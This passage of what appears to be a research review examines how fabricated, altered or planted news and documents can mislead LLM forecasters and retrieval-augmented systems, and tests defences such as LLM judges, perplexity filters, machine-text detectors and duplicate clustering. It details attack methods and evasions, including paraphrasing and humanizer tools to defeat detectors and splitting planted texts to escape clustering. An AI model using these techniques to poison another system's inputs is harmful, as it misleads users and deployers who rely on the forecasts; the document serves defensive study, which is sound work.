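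The stricter relevance cut-off made the attack more effective. The cautious forecaster kept five articles, of which 3.7 on average were fabricated, while the standard one kept ten, of which 4.1 were. The average shift, after subtracting the placebo, was 0.22 in the cautious forecaster and 0.18 in the standard one. A deployer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the cautious version, because without an attack it scored 0.184 against the standard version's 0.250 (lower is better).

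The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut-off, because the cautious forecaster also had a different prompt and a lower limit on the number of articles. Its prompt allowed a large move away from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. A fabricated article can easily appear to report such developments by naming officials and giving exact figures, so the advice to be sceptical may have done little against it.

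### Asking a model whether an article is fabricated

Companies already sell tools that screen retrieved text for hidden instructions or private data before a model uses it. Zhang and Stadie applied the same idea to fabricated news. After the search, the forecasting model reads each of the five passages separately, along with the current date, and judges whether that passage is fabricated. The system drops the flagged passages, and the same model forecasts from the rest.

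The judge removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles. On 100 stock questions, the reversal rate fell from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% from rerunning the forecasts. On a second set of stock questions, from ForecastBench, the rate fell from 67% to 17%.

The judge removed 34% of all genuine passages, but 47% of the recent genuine articles that the system had not yet seen. A forecaster searches the news mainly for recent developments, so this filter removes many of the genuine articles that would be most useful.

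The damage depends heavily on which model is judging. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie showed 975 passages, one at a time, to four models.

| Judge | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

Claude caught every fabrication, but it flagged so much genuine news that its flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. GLM's flag has a ratio of about 4.6, but GLM missed 8% of the fabrications. A deployer who compared judges only by how many fabrications they caught would choose one of the three that discard the most genuine news.

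The filter removed all five passages in 5% of cases, leaving the model to forecast from the question alone. If removals were independent, this would have happened in only about 0.5% of sets with five genuine passages and a little over 1% of sets with four genuine and one fabricated, so the removals cluster. Some of the clustering comes from differences between judges, and some may come from questions on which all the recent news sounds unlikely.

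Even without an attack, 27% of the decisions changed when the filter was applied. Repeating the forecasts with no filter changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points.

In many of the changed forecasts, the predicted move became too small to act on. Zhang and Stadie had set in advance the smallest predicted move that a user would act on, such as 1.5% for a stock over five days. Of the forecasts that met this threshold without the filter, only 37% still met it in the same direction with the filter on, though ordinary variation between runs presumably explains part of the drop. Under attack, the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 16% to 29%. A user might accept this in exchange for safety, but a forecaster is less useful if it often gives no usable answer.

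Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from the filter but, as in Lu and Zhang's allowlist test, the systems had little accuracy to lose. Without an attack, they predicted the direction correctly on 48% of the 183 stock questions, about as often as a coin toss would. The test also covered only stock questions, a single search and three of the five models. Losing a third of the genuine passages could reduce accuracy more on political or economic questions, where news may help more, but nobody has yet measured this.

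### Why the judge cannot check recent news

Most of the news a forecaster reads covers events after the judge's training data ends. In one example from Zhang and Stadie, a fabricated article reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion over its streaming bundles. The re-implemented xAI system found the article through its own search, and its five-day forecast for Disney's shares went from a 1.4% gain to a 2.4% loss. A judge's training data can confirm that the commission exists and that Disney sells streaming bundles, but it doesn't cover that week in June 2026. This judge also had no search tool and saw one passage at a time, so it could not look for a second report.

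*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests models on claims about invented people, so the models cannot have prior knowledge of them. The models almost never accepted a claim without a report, but with a report they accepted false claims at nearly the same rate as true ones.

A judge with no information about an event has to rely largely on how plausible it sounds, and real news often sounds implausible. In one case from *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model flagged a genuine construction accident as fake because it rated the injury, an impalement on a steel bar, as highly improbable. A model that could consult outside evidence wrongly treated a lack of coverage as proof that nothing had happened. A search tool might therefore help the judge on major events but make it less accurate on questions that few outlets cover.

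*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found a similar limit in older models. GPT-4o and GLM were very good at catching false stories about well-known people, such as one about the late Kobe Bryant returning to the Lakers, but they were unsure about unlikely recent events. Even with retrieved sources, they could not reach a verdict on a significant share of the claims.

An article's text gives some indication of whether it is fake. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items published after its training, and the model correctly classified 74.5% of them as real or fake. Answering "real" every time would have scored 57%. A method in which models debate each item raised accuracy to 84%. However, the items came from a site that debunks internet rumours, and such rumours may be easier to recognize than articles written to look like routine news.

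The models did better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated. They then picked the fabricated one in 94% of cases, where guessing would have given 20%. The models are apparently much better at ranking passages by how suspicious they seem than at deciding whether a particular passage is false.

A filter could use this result by always dropping the most suspicious of the five passages. On an unattacked question it would lose one genuine passage in five, less than the 34% that the judge removed. An attacker could respond by publishing two articles, since the filter drops only one. Zhang and Stadie did not test such a filter, and the 94% might fall without the assurance that a fabrication is present.

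Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that reads only the content can tell a fabricated report of an arrest from a genuine one in the same form. They think only the report's origin or the trader's own market data can distinguish the two. This seems right for fabrications as short as theirs, which are about thirty words long. Longer articles give a judge more evidence, as the 94% suggests, but an attacker can also copy most of the text from a real article.

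### Changing one fact in a genuine article

Zhang and Stadie took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each to push the forecast in the direction the attacker wanted. A report on a company's quarterly results might keep its quotations, dates and background but give a different revenue figure. They checked that exactly one element had changed and that each article still read as competent news.

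The judge removed 35% of these altered articles and 34% of ordinary genuine passages, so its flag carried almost no information about whether someone had tampered with an article. Altered articles evade the judge because it relies on how a passage reads as a whole, and nearly everything in them is real.

The altered articles were also much less effective. They reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for fully invented ones, and the 32% rate was the same with the filter on or off. Rerunning the forecasts with no article reversed 17%, so the altered fact added roughly 15 points, though with only 46 questions the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The judge therefore still helps against an attacker who knows about it, because it takes away the most effective kind of article. A system's own search found the altered articles somewhat more often than the invented ones (26%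 of runs compared with 17%), which offsets a little of the attacker's loss.

Both pairs of researchers also tested a different defence, which takes the median of several forecasts made from separate evidence. It worked until the attacker's articles reached most of those forecasts.

### Domain checks, paid wires and the live web

Lu and Zhang recommend verified domains or signed feeds but tested only labels, and Zhang and Stadie tested no allowlist. An allowlist that checks where an article was really published should have stopped the falsely labeled articles, since none of the listed publishers had them on their sites. It would also have stopped the Disney story, which carried the made-up address of an unknown site.

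Fabricated articles on a paid press-release wire would be harder to screen out because, as Zhang and Stadie note, an allowlist would admit the wire. Neither pair of researchers placed an article on one, so there is no measurement of how often a forecaster would retrieve such an article or how much weight a model would give it.

Neither pair published anything on the live web. Zhang and Stadie ruled this out because real investors could have read the false financial news. The attack would probably be harder there, since a crawler could miss the article. A company might also deny the story within hours, whereas a frozen archive contains no denials of invented events.

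Wang and Saxena came closest to testing competing news when they surrounded one fabricated report with up to 240 other headlines. The report changed the trader's decision every time, but none of those headlines contradicted it. A forecaster asked about next week may have to answer before any denial appears, while a month allows more time for a correction. Fabricated articles were also less effective at the longer range. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, they reversed 72% of single-search stock forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30.

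## Laboratory tests of perplexity filters and machine-text detectors

The perplexity filter that Lu and Zhang tested dropped articles with unusually predictable wording. Many security researchers have used perplexity the opposite way, to catch text too strange for a person to have written. Most of their tests involve systems that answer factual questions from a stored collection of documents. Planting a text there is much like publishing a fabricated article for a forecaster to find, except that a factual question, unlike a forecasting question, already has a correct answer that the model may remember.

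### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

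One very unlikely token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If the example had a fifth token with a probability of 0.0001, its perplexity would rise from 2.83 to 14.5. In an equally predictable article of 400 tokens, the same addition would raise it only to 2.89, so a perplexity filter can miss a short string of nonsense in a long article.

Some attacks optimise text token by token to make a retriever rank a document highly. The result often looks like gibberish and has high perplexity, so a filter that drops everything above a perplexity threshold can catch it. Low perplexity suggests ordinary machine prose, so screening for that requires a filter that drops everything below a threshold.

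A single perplexity threshold can't catch both gibberish and fluent machine prose, because gibberish scores high and fluent machine prose scores low. A deployer could set a threshold at each end, but if each discards 5% of genuine articles, the filter loses 10% in total, and an attacker can still write text that scores between the two.

### Planted texts that read normally

Most later work builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). They planted five texts per question in collections of millions of documents, and the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Each text has one part that gets it retrieved and another that supports the false answer. In the white-box version, the attacker can inspect the retriever, and an algorithm swaps tokens in the first part to raise the text's rank, which produces gibberish. In the black-box version, the attacker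 cannot inspect the retriever and uses the question itself as the first part, so the text contains no gibberish.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, compared both versions with their own attack, in which several language models draft and revise each text as a whole. Removing texts with high perplexity cut the white-box attack's success rate to below 10% on every model tested, but changed the results of their own attack by less than five percentage points. Without a filter, their attack made GPT-4o give the false answer to 92% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, when the model received five passages.

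A text can have low perplexity and still be badly written. In one of the sample texts, the false claim that a microscope slide goes on the eyepiece appears three times, with the user's question repeated in the middle. A person would probably find this odd, but repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict, so the repetition may even have lowered the perplexity.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows neither the retriever nor the questions that users will ask. The attack rewrites a genuine document to include a false claim. On biomedical questions, the planted texts and the genuine documents both had a median log-perplexity of about 1.0, while texts from GCG, a token-by-token method, had a median of nearly 5.0. The table converts these to ordinary perplexities, assuming natural logarithms, and adds the values from Lu and Zhang's news archive.

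| Test | Scoring model | Genuine text | Text with optimised tokens | Fluent planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (means) | GPT-2 | 49 | 488 | 43 |
| Chen and colleagues (medians) | Qwen3-4B | about 2.7 | nearly 150 | about 2.7 |
| Lu and Zhang (medians) | The model that wrote the articles | 8.9 | Not tested | 2.9 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and predicts most text less accurately than a newer model does, and the kind of text differs between rows. A threshold from one test would therefore be useless in another, and a deployer has to reset it after changing the scoring model.

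Results on the GCG texts also overstate how useful the perplexity filter is. In 1,000 trials on biomedical questions, the retriever never ranked a GCG text in its top five results, so a filter that caught them all would have prevented nothing. The fluent texts reached the top five in 76% of trials, and the system then repeated the false claim 78% of the time. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out planted documents, it found only 2.6% of the fluent ones and flagged no genuine documents. The judges that Zhang and Stadie tested instead flagged far too much genuine news.

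Rewriting the retrieved documents before the model reads them doesn't help much either. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased every document, the system still repeated the false claim in 74% of the trials in which it had retrieved the planted text, compared with 78% without paraphrasing. This is expected, since a good paraphrase keeps the claim. The summaries in a forecasting pipeline probably offer no more protection, because they also keep the main claim.

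Gibberish may still be useful to an attacker who only wants to push good documents out of the results. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that aims to fill the top results with useless documents. Its texts have much lower perplexity than those from older token-swapping methods, though a person would still find them meaningless. An attacker who works token by token can also reject any candidate text whose perplexity is outside the normal range, which weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

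### When the planted text is more fluent than the genuine one

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DEJA that makes a system's answers vague instead of false. A planted document suggests that sources conflict or that the matter is unsettled, and the system gives a polite, noncommittal answer. An AI forecaster attacked this way might give a probability near 0.5 with a long explanation of why the evidence is mixed.

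They used perplexity from Llama-2-7B to separate planted from genuine documents and reported the AUC (area under the curve), in this case the chance that a randomly chosen planted document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Question set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 0.760 |
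| FiQA (personal finance) | 0.197 |

On the finance questions, the genuine document had the higher perplexity in about 80% of pairs. The genuine texts in FiQA are largely posts by internet users, with slang and loose grammar, while a language model wrote the planted ones. A filter that drops high-perplexity text would therefore mostly discard answers written by people.

Reversing the filter would raise the AUC to 0.803 on the finance questions but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA. The right direction therefore depends on the genuine documents in the collection as well as on the attack. A news search mixes edited agency copy with local reports, blogs and transcripts, so a single direction may not suit every source. A deployer could set a separate threshold for each type of source, but that requires knowing the type, which an attacker can misstate.

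Retrieving more documents did little against these attacks. When the system that Chen and colleagues attacked read 20 documents instead of five, a planted text among them led to the false claim in 63% of cases, down from 78%. But the wider search found the planted text in 95% of trials, up from 76%, so about 60% of all answers still contained the false claim. The vague-answer attack worked about as well, or slightly better, when the system read ten documents instead of four. Where genuine documents do dilute an attack, a filter that discards many of them removes some of this protection.

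### Comparing one part of a text with another

A whole-text score can miss a planted text that is half gibberish and half fluent. Suppose its first half has a log-perplexity of 6 and its second half 3, for an average of 4.5. A genuine technical report might score 4.5 throughout. The averages are the same, but the planted text has a gap of 3 between its halves and the report has none. (These values are invented.)

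Cheng, Sun and colleagues built a filter called RAGuard on this idea (*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, 2025). It retrieves three times as many texts as the system needs, so that some remain after filtering. It then splits each text in two and calculates the average negative log-probability of each half, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. For a baseline, it does the same for 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection.

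The filter drops a text if the difference between its halves falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the normal range. It also drops a text if its stranger half is in the top 2.5%, which catches texts that are gibberish throughout. A third test drops texts that are unusually similar to the question, since an attacker's text has to match the question to be retrieved.

On Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG texts planted in the collection, the results were as follows.

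| Filter | Genuine texts removed | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 69.7% | 40.7% |
| Perplexity in separate windows | 20.4% | 29.2% |
| RAGuard | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The whole-text filter is probably better than this result suggests. It removed 19.7% of genuine texts when there was no attack, and planting other texts should not make a fixed threshold remove so many more. The threshold or the sample must have changed between the two tests. Even so, 19.7% is a lot of genuine texts to lose to a filter that misses two-fifths of the planted ones.

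RAGuard's result is surprisingly good. Its first test cuts 2.5% of ordinary texts at each end, so it should remove 5% by itself, yet all three tests together removed only 2.8%. On HotpotQA, they removed 9.9%. The similarity test is also puzzling because its threshold comes from the same random sample. Most texts in that sample would be unrelated to the question, so one would expect the test to flag nearly every relevant passage as too similar.

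For a forecaster, the similarity test would be the riskiest part, because it flags close matches, and a genuine article about the exact event in question is the most useful one to keep. The comparison between halves could also remove genuine news. Company announcements often end with a standard paragraph about the firm, and market reports may switch from prose to a list of prices, so their halves can differ as much as those of a planted text.

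Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard also withstood two attacks they designed to evade it. Their other tests covered four older attacks but none of the fluent ones above. A text that a language model writes or revises as a whole has no join between a strange part and a normal part, so comparing its halves probably does little to detect it.

Retrieving more texts helps only if more genuine, relevant texts exist. Most of the test questions had five or fewer, and the system's answers became less accurate once the attacker planted more than seven texts. If a forecast question has only two relevant genuine articles, tripling the number of search results would mostly add irrelevant ones.

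### How machine-text detectors work

Perplexity alone is not enough to detect fluent machine text, because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. Machine text on an unusual subject can therefore look human. *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model asked to write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The output contains surprising words because the request did, and a filter that has only the text cannot take the request into account.

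Their detector, Binoculars, adjusts for a passage's subject by estimating how surprising any text would be at the same point in it. It uses two closely related language models and works in three steps.

1. The first model reads the text, and the detector calculates the log-perplexity.
2. At every position, the detector measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second model. The average over all positions is the log of the cross-perplexity: −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v), where i runs over the positions, v over all possible next tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for v given the preceding tokens.
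3. The detector divides the first number by the second. A low ratio suggests machine text.

In an invented example, the capybara text and a newspaper article both have a log-perplexity of 2.4, so a perplexity filter can't separate them. The models' predictions vary widely on the capybara text's subject, so its log cross-perplexity is 3.0 and its ratio of log-perplexity to log cross-perplexity is 0.8. The newspaper article has a log cross-perplexity of 2.4 and a ratio of 1.0, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two texts.

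Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), compares the text with alternatives that a language model could have written in its place. At each position, the detector keeps the preceding text fixed and looks at the other tokens that the model might have chosen. From these it calculates the average log-probability of the alternatives, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. If the actual text has a log-probability of L, the score is

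(L − μ) / σ.

If a text has a log-probability of −900 and the alternatives average −950 with a standard deviation of 20, the score is 2.5. The text is much more probable than most of its alternatives, which suggests that a model wrote it. A human text with a log-probability of −970 and the same average and standard deviation for its alternatives would score −1. Bao and colleagues call this measure conditional probability curvature, because machine text tends to be near a peak in the model's probabilities, where most changes make it less likely.

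Unlike either of these methods, a trained classifier learns from examples of human and machine writing, using whatever features distinguish them. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how its developers keep a commercial classifier from learning a text's subject instead of its style. For each human document, they have a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of similar length. They then run the classifier on more human text, generate mirrors of the documents it wrongly flags, and train it again. Such classifiers need further training as new language models appear.

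### Detection rates before and after rewriting

A detector gives each text a score, and the user has to choose a threshold for flagging texts as machine-written. Researchers usually choose one that wrongly flags a fixed share of human texts, such as 1%, and report how much machine text the detector catches at that threshold. Readers can then compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, which a single accuracy figure doesn't allow.

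Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected more than 90% of the text from ChatGPT and other models while flagging 0.01% of human text. In Zhang and Stadie's test, a version of Binoculars that used two GPT-2 models scored most fabricated articles as no more suspicious than genuine news. The two results are hard to compare because the tests used different scoring models, different text-generating models and different kinds of text.

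A broader test suggests that such high rates don't hold in all conditions. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, assembled more than six million texts from eleven language models and ran twelve detectors on them. The detectors made errors on text from unfamiliar models, and also after simple changes in how a model picks its words, such as a penalty for repetition. The more random word choice that got past Lu and Zhang's filter is another such change.

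Paraphrasing can be much more damaging because it changes the wording that a detector measures but keeps the story the same. *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested this on DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT. Paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a threshold that flagged 1% of human text. The retrieval defence requires the company that runs the language model to store all the model's output and search it for similar text. This does not help a forecaster if the attacker runs an open model on a private computer.

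Commercial "humanizers" offer the same kind of rewriting as a service. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizing and paraphrasing tools and found that many existing detectors failed on their output. Their own detector, trained on humanized text, still worked. All three work for Pangram, which sells the detector, but an outside test reached a similar result. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open one. They found that Pangram's detector had error rates close to zero, even on humanized text, and was the only one that could keep false alarms at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

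Older open detectors apparently fail once an attacker rewrites the text, but the best commercial detector held up in 2025. However, an attacker needs only one article to pass, and these tests used ready-made tools and didn't include an attacker willing to try many versions of a single article.

### People whom detectors mistake for machines

False alarms are more common for some writers than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as machine-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren.

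The likely reason is that people who write in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which have low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.6%.

The detectors in that test are now old, and Binoculars did far better on a different collection of essays by non-native speakers. The result still matters for anyone who screens news with plain perplexity, because such a filter may flag English-language reports from countries where few people speak English at home as machine-written. Those reports could be the only English sources on a local election or a mining dispute.

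A detector may also flag an article that a reporter wrote and then had a language model shorten, translate or correct for grammar. The flag is partly right, since the model chose some of the words, but readers can't tell from it whether the reporter interviewed anyone.

### How much genuine news is machine-written

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classified about 9% of the articles as partly or fully machine-written. Small local papers had more of this text than large ones. The rate also varied by owner and topic, and was among the highest for weather and technology. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

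They also checked 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to contain machine-written text as news articles from the same papers. Even prestigious outlets therefore publish some machine-written text.

The 9% is a detector's estimate, and Pangram's founders co-wrote the paper. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human articles, those errors would make up only about a twentieth of the flagged articles, so the finding doesn't depend on a perfect detector. But the estimate covers American newspapers in one summer, and the share may well differ elsewhere or today.

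This affects any test that uses recent news as its sample of human writing. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly free of its output, but later text may contain it. The news in both sets of forecasting experiments is from 2024 or later, so the articles treated as genuine probably include some written by machines. Zhang and Stadie found that most fabricated articles scored within the range of genuine news, but part of that range may have come from other machine text.

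Machine-written text in genuine news also limits how well a threshold can work. Lu and Zhang allowed their filter to discard 5% of genuine news. If 9% of that news was machine-written, the filter must have let some machine text through. It could catch every fabricated article only if those articles were more predictable than much of the machine-written text in genuine news. That may be true of articles from a small, older model, but an attacker can use the same writing tools as a newspaper.

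### From "machine-written" to "false"

A very accurate machine-text detector can still be a poor test for fabrication. At the rates Hans and colleagues reported, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 9,000 (90% / 0.01%) as evidence that a machine wrote the text. A flag is evidence that the text is false only if flags are more common among false articles than among true ones.

Suppose a language model wrote every fabricated article and 9% of genuine ones, and a detector always identifies machine-written text correctly. A fabricated article would then be about 11 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.09), compared with about 3 times for Zhang and Stadie's judge. But in a collection of 1,000 articles, ten of them fabricated, the filter would remove all ten along with 89 genuine ones, so about nine in ten of the removed articles would be genuine.

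An attacker who paraphrases fabricated articles can make a detector flag them less often than genuine ones, because honest newspapers have no reason to hide their use of AI so carefully. Suppose, using Krishna and colleagues' figures for DetectGPT, that the detector catches 70.3% of the machine-written articles in honest papers, flags 1% of the human-written ones and catches 4.6% of the paraphrased fabrications. It would flag about 7.2% of genuine articles and only 4.6% of fabricated ones, so a flagged article would be less likely to be fabricated than one that passed. Better detectors avoid this problem as long as they can still catch text that the latest tools have rewritten.

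The losses would also cluster on certain questions. If a detector flags 9% of genuine articles independently, a question with two articles loses both about 0.8% of the time. If both come from a local chain that uses a model to write a hypothetical 30% of its articles, the chance is 9%, and higher if the chain uses the model for all stories on that topic. Since small papers use more machine text, an authorship filter would do the most damage on questions that only small papers cover.

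Even a perfect authorship detector would miss a fabricated article that a person wrote. It would probably also classify Zhang and Stadie's altered articles as human, because people wrote almost every sentence in them.

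## Tests of duplicate and coordination detection

Duplicate detection measures how much an article shares with other articles, regardless of who wrote it. When a program finds a group of copies, it can keep one and drop the rest, or it can treat the similarity as a sign of an attack and drop the whole group. Both policies can use the same software, but dropping whole groups makes a forecaster miss far more genuine news.

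### Finding copied text

The standard method breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. "The minister offered to resign on Monday" contains five three-word shingles, from "the minister offered" to "resign on Monday". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both texts combined. If a copy says "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", the sentences share four of six shingles, a similarity of 0.67. If it says "threatened" instead of "offered", three shingles change and the sentences share only two of eight, a similarity of 0.25.

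Comparing every pair of articles is impractical in a large archive. The 17.4 million articles that Lu and Zhang collected make about 150 trillion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for the search engine AltaVista, replaces each article with a short list of numbers:

1. A hash function turns every shingle into an effectively random number, always the same number for the same shingle.
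2. The program keeps the smallest number in each article.
3. It repeats this with other hash functions, for example 100 in all.

Each distinct shingle in two articles is equally likely to have the smallest number. The articles keep the same number only if the shingle with that number appears in both. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles across both articles, which is the Jaccard similarity. If 60 of the 100 numbers match, the similarity is about 0.6.

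A technique called banding then finds likely copies without comparing every pair. The program cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two articles only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For articles with similarity s, a given band matches with probability sʳ, so the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of five numbers, the chance rises steeply at middling similarities.

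| Similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | Over 99.9% |

Shingle matching works very well on reprints but badly on paraphrases. If an attacker replaces one word in five at random, only about a third of five-word shingles survive, the similarity falls to about 0.2, and the program almost never compares the two articles. A language model can rewrite an article far more thoroughly than that.

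Shingles may be more useful against the altered articles that Zhang and Stadie made by changing one fact in a genuine report. Changing one word in a 400-word article leaves a similarity of about 0.98, so the program would group the altered version with the original if it had both. It could then show the deployer the figure that differs. But if the program kept only one copy, it could just as well keep the altered one. Honest newspapers also change figures when they correct or update a story. Nobody seems to have tested this on a forecaster.

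### Similar meanings and shared servers

A program can find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups texts with similar embeddings. Embeddings catch much more rewording than shingles do, but articles by two reporters who attended the same press conference will also have similar embeddings.

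Other signs of coordination lie outside the text. Sites under common control may share a server, a page template or an advertising account, and they may publish the same items within minutes of each other. Rewording the articles does not remove these signs. However, local newspapers with one owner also share servers and templates, and hundreds of papers publish an agency report as soon as it arrives. A forecaster also sees little of this information if its search tool returns only text and a web address.

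The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is an example of large-scale coordination. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described 193 of the network's sites in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The sites shared a server address, page structure and set of outside links. VIGINUM found that all their content was reposted from Russian and pro-Russian social media accounts, many of them Telegram channels, and from Russian news agencies and official websites. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least three million articles a year.

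Collapsing copies suits this network well, because 40 sites carrying one Telegram post become one item. The program must match texts across languages, since a translation shares almost no shingles with its original. It may also fail to find the origin, because a news index might not include Telegram. If the network has copied a real ministry statement, dropping the whole group would be a mistake, because that would also remove the agency report of the statement.

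A smaller attacker can avoid leaving such a trail. Ten articles on ten separately registered domains, hosted by different companies, would not share a server or template, and the attacker can easily spread them over a week.

### Treating similarity as suspicion

Several defences for question-answering systems drop groups of similar texts. Texts planted for one question tend to resemble each other because the same model wrote them to support the same false answer. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), for example, describes a filter that excludes documents too close to the centre of a cluster. Researchers usually test these defences with PoisonedRAG texts and report the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

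*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one. It drops that cluster only if its members also share wording, to avoid discarding genuine texts that happen to be near a false one. In tests on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this step cut attack success from 93% to 2% when 40% of the retrieved texts were false. With one false text, attack success fell only from 73% to 50%, because a single text has no copies to cluster with. Without any attack, the step lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

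Such results would be worse for a forecaster, because a forecasting model has no memory of last week's news. When every retrieved text was false, the model still answered 67% of questions correctly after the clustering step, close to the 70% it scored with no texts at all. It was presumably answering from memory once clustering had removed the false texts.

The full version of TrustRAG also compares the texts with what the model learned in training, which lowered attack success to 9% when there was one false text. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a similar check and tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training. The check abstained on all ten, which is better than guessing but gives a forecaster no protection.

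Their clustering step sorts 50 retrieved texts into three clusters and keeps only the largest, the reverse of TrustRAG's approach. On Natural Questions, this reduced attack success from 67% to 33%. Adding a test for texts that open with the user's question reduced it to 3%, but that test alone reduced it to 4%, so clustering contributed little. An attacker can avoid the test by paraphrasing the question. Against paraphrased attacks, the two steps together reduced attack success only from 45% to 32% on Natural Questions and from 77% to 44% on HotpotQA.

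In the paraphrased attack, clustering removed an average of 17 of the 50 texts on Natural Questions and 14 on HotpotQA. About half of the five false texts survived on each dataset, so clustering must have discarded roughly 32% and 27% of the genuine texts. A false text was therefore only 1.5 to 2 times as likely to be removed as a genuine one. Many of the genuine texts were probably irrelevant to the question, so the loss of useful evidence may have been smaller. The method also needs many texts to work. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time, which suggests that the method would fail on forecast questions with little coverage.

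The most informative test of what such a defence does to honest copies comes from Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*. Their defence retrieves ten texts and collapses near-duplicates, defined as pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.98. It then clusters the remaining texts and drops the most suspicious cluster of three or more. A cluster's suspicion score is

relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness,

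where compactness is the inverse of the average distance from the cluster's centre.

With Llama-2-13B and five false texts per question, the defence cut attack success from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 80% to 2% on Natural Questions, while discarding 3% and 6% of the genuine texts respectively. It remained effective when the attacker split the five texts into groups of three and two with different meanings. An attacker who could see the defence's output and chose the five most scattered texts from 15 candidates succeeded 23% of the time.

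Jiao and colleagues then ran the defence with no attack. They added near-identical copies of correct passages in one version and honest paraphrases in another.

| Search results, no attack | Collapsed as near-duplicates, per question | Dropped as a suspicious cluster, per question | Genuine texts lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.34 | 0.80 | 11% | 90% |
| With honest copies | 2.22 | 0.50 | 27% | 90% |
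| With honest paraphrases | 0 | 3.56 | 36% | 72% |

Collapsing copies removed more than two texts per question without affecting accuracy, because the remaining text contained the same information. Dropping clusters of paraphrases removed the evidence, and accuracy fell by 18 points. The false-removal rates, 27% and 36%, are close enough to hide much of this difference. Coverage is the better measure if it counts distinct reports instead of texts.

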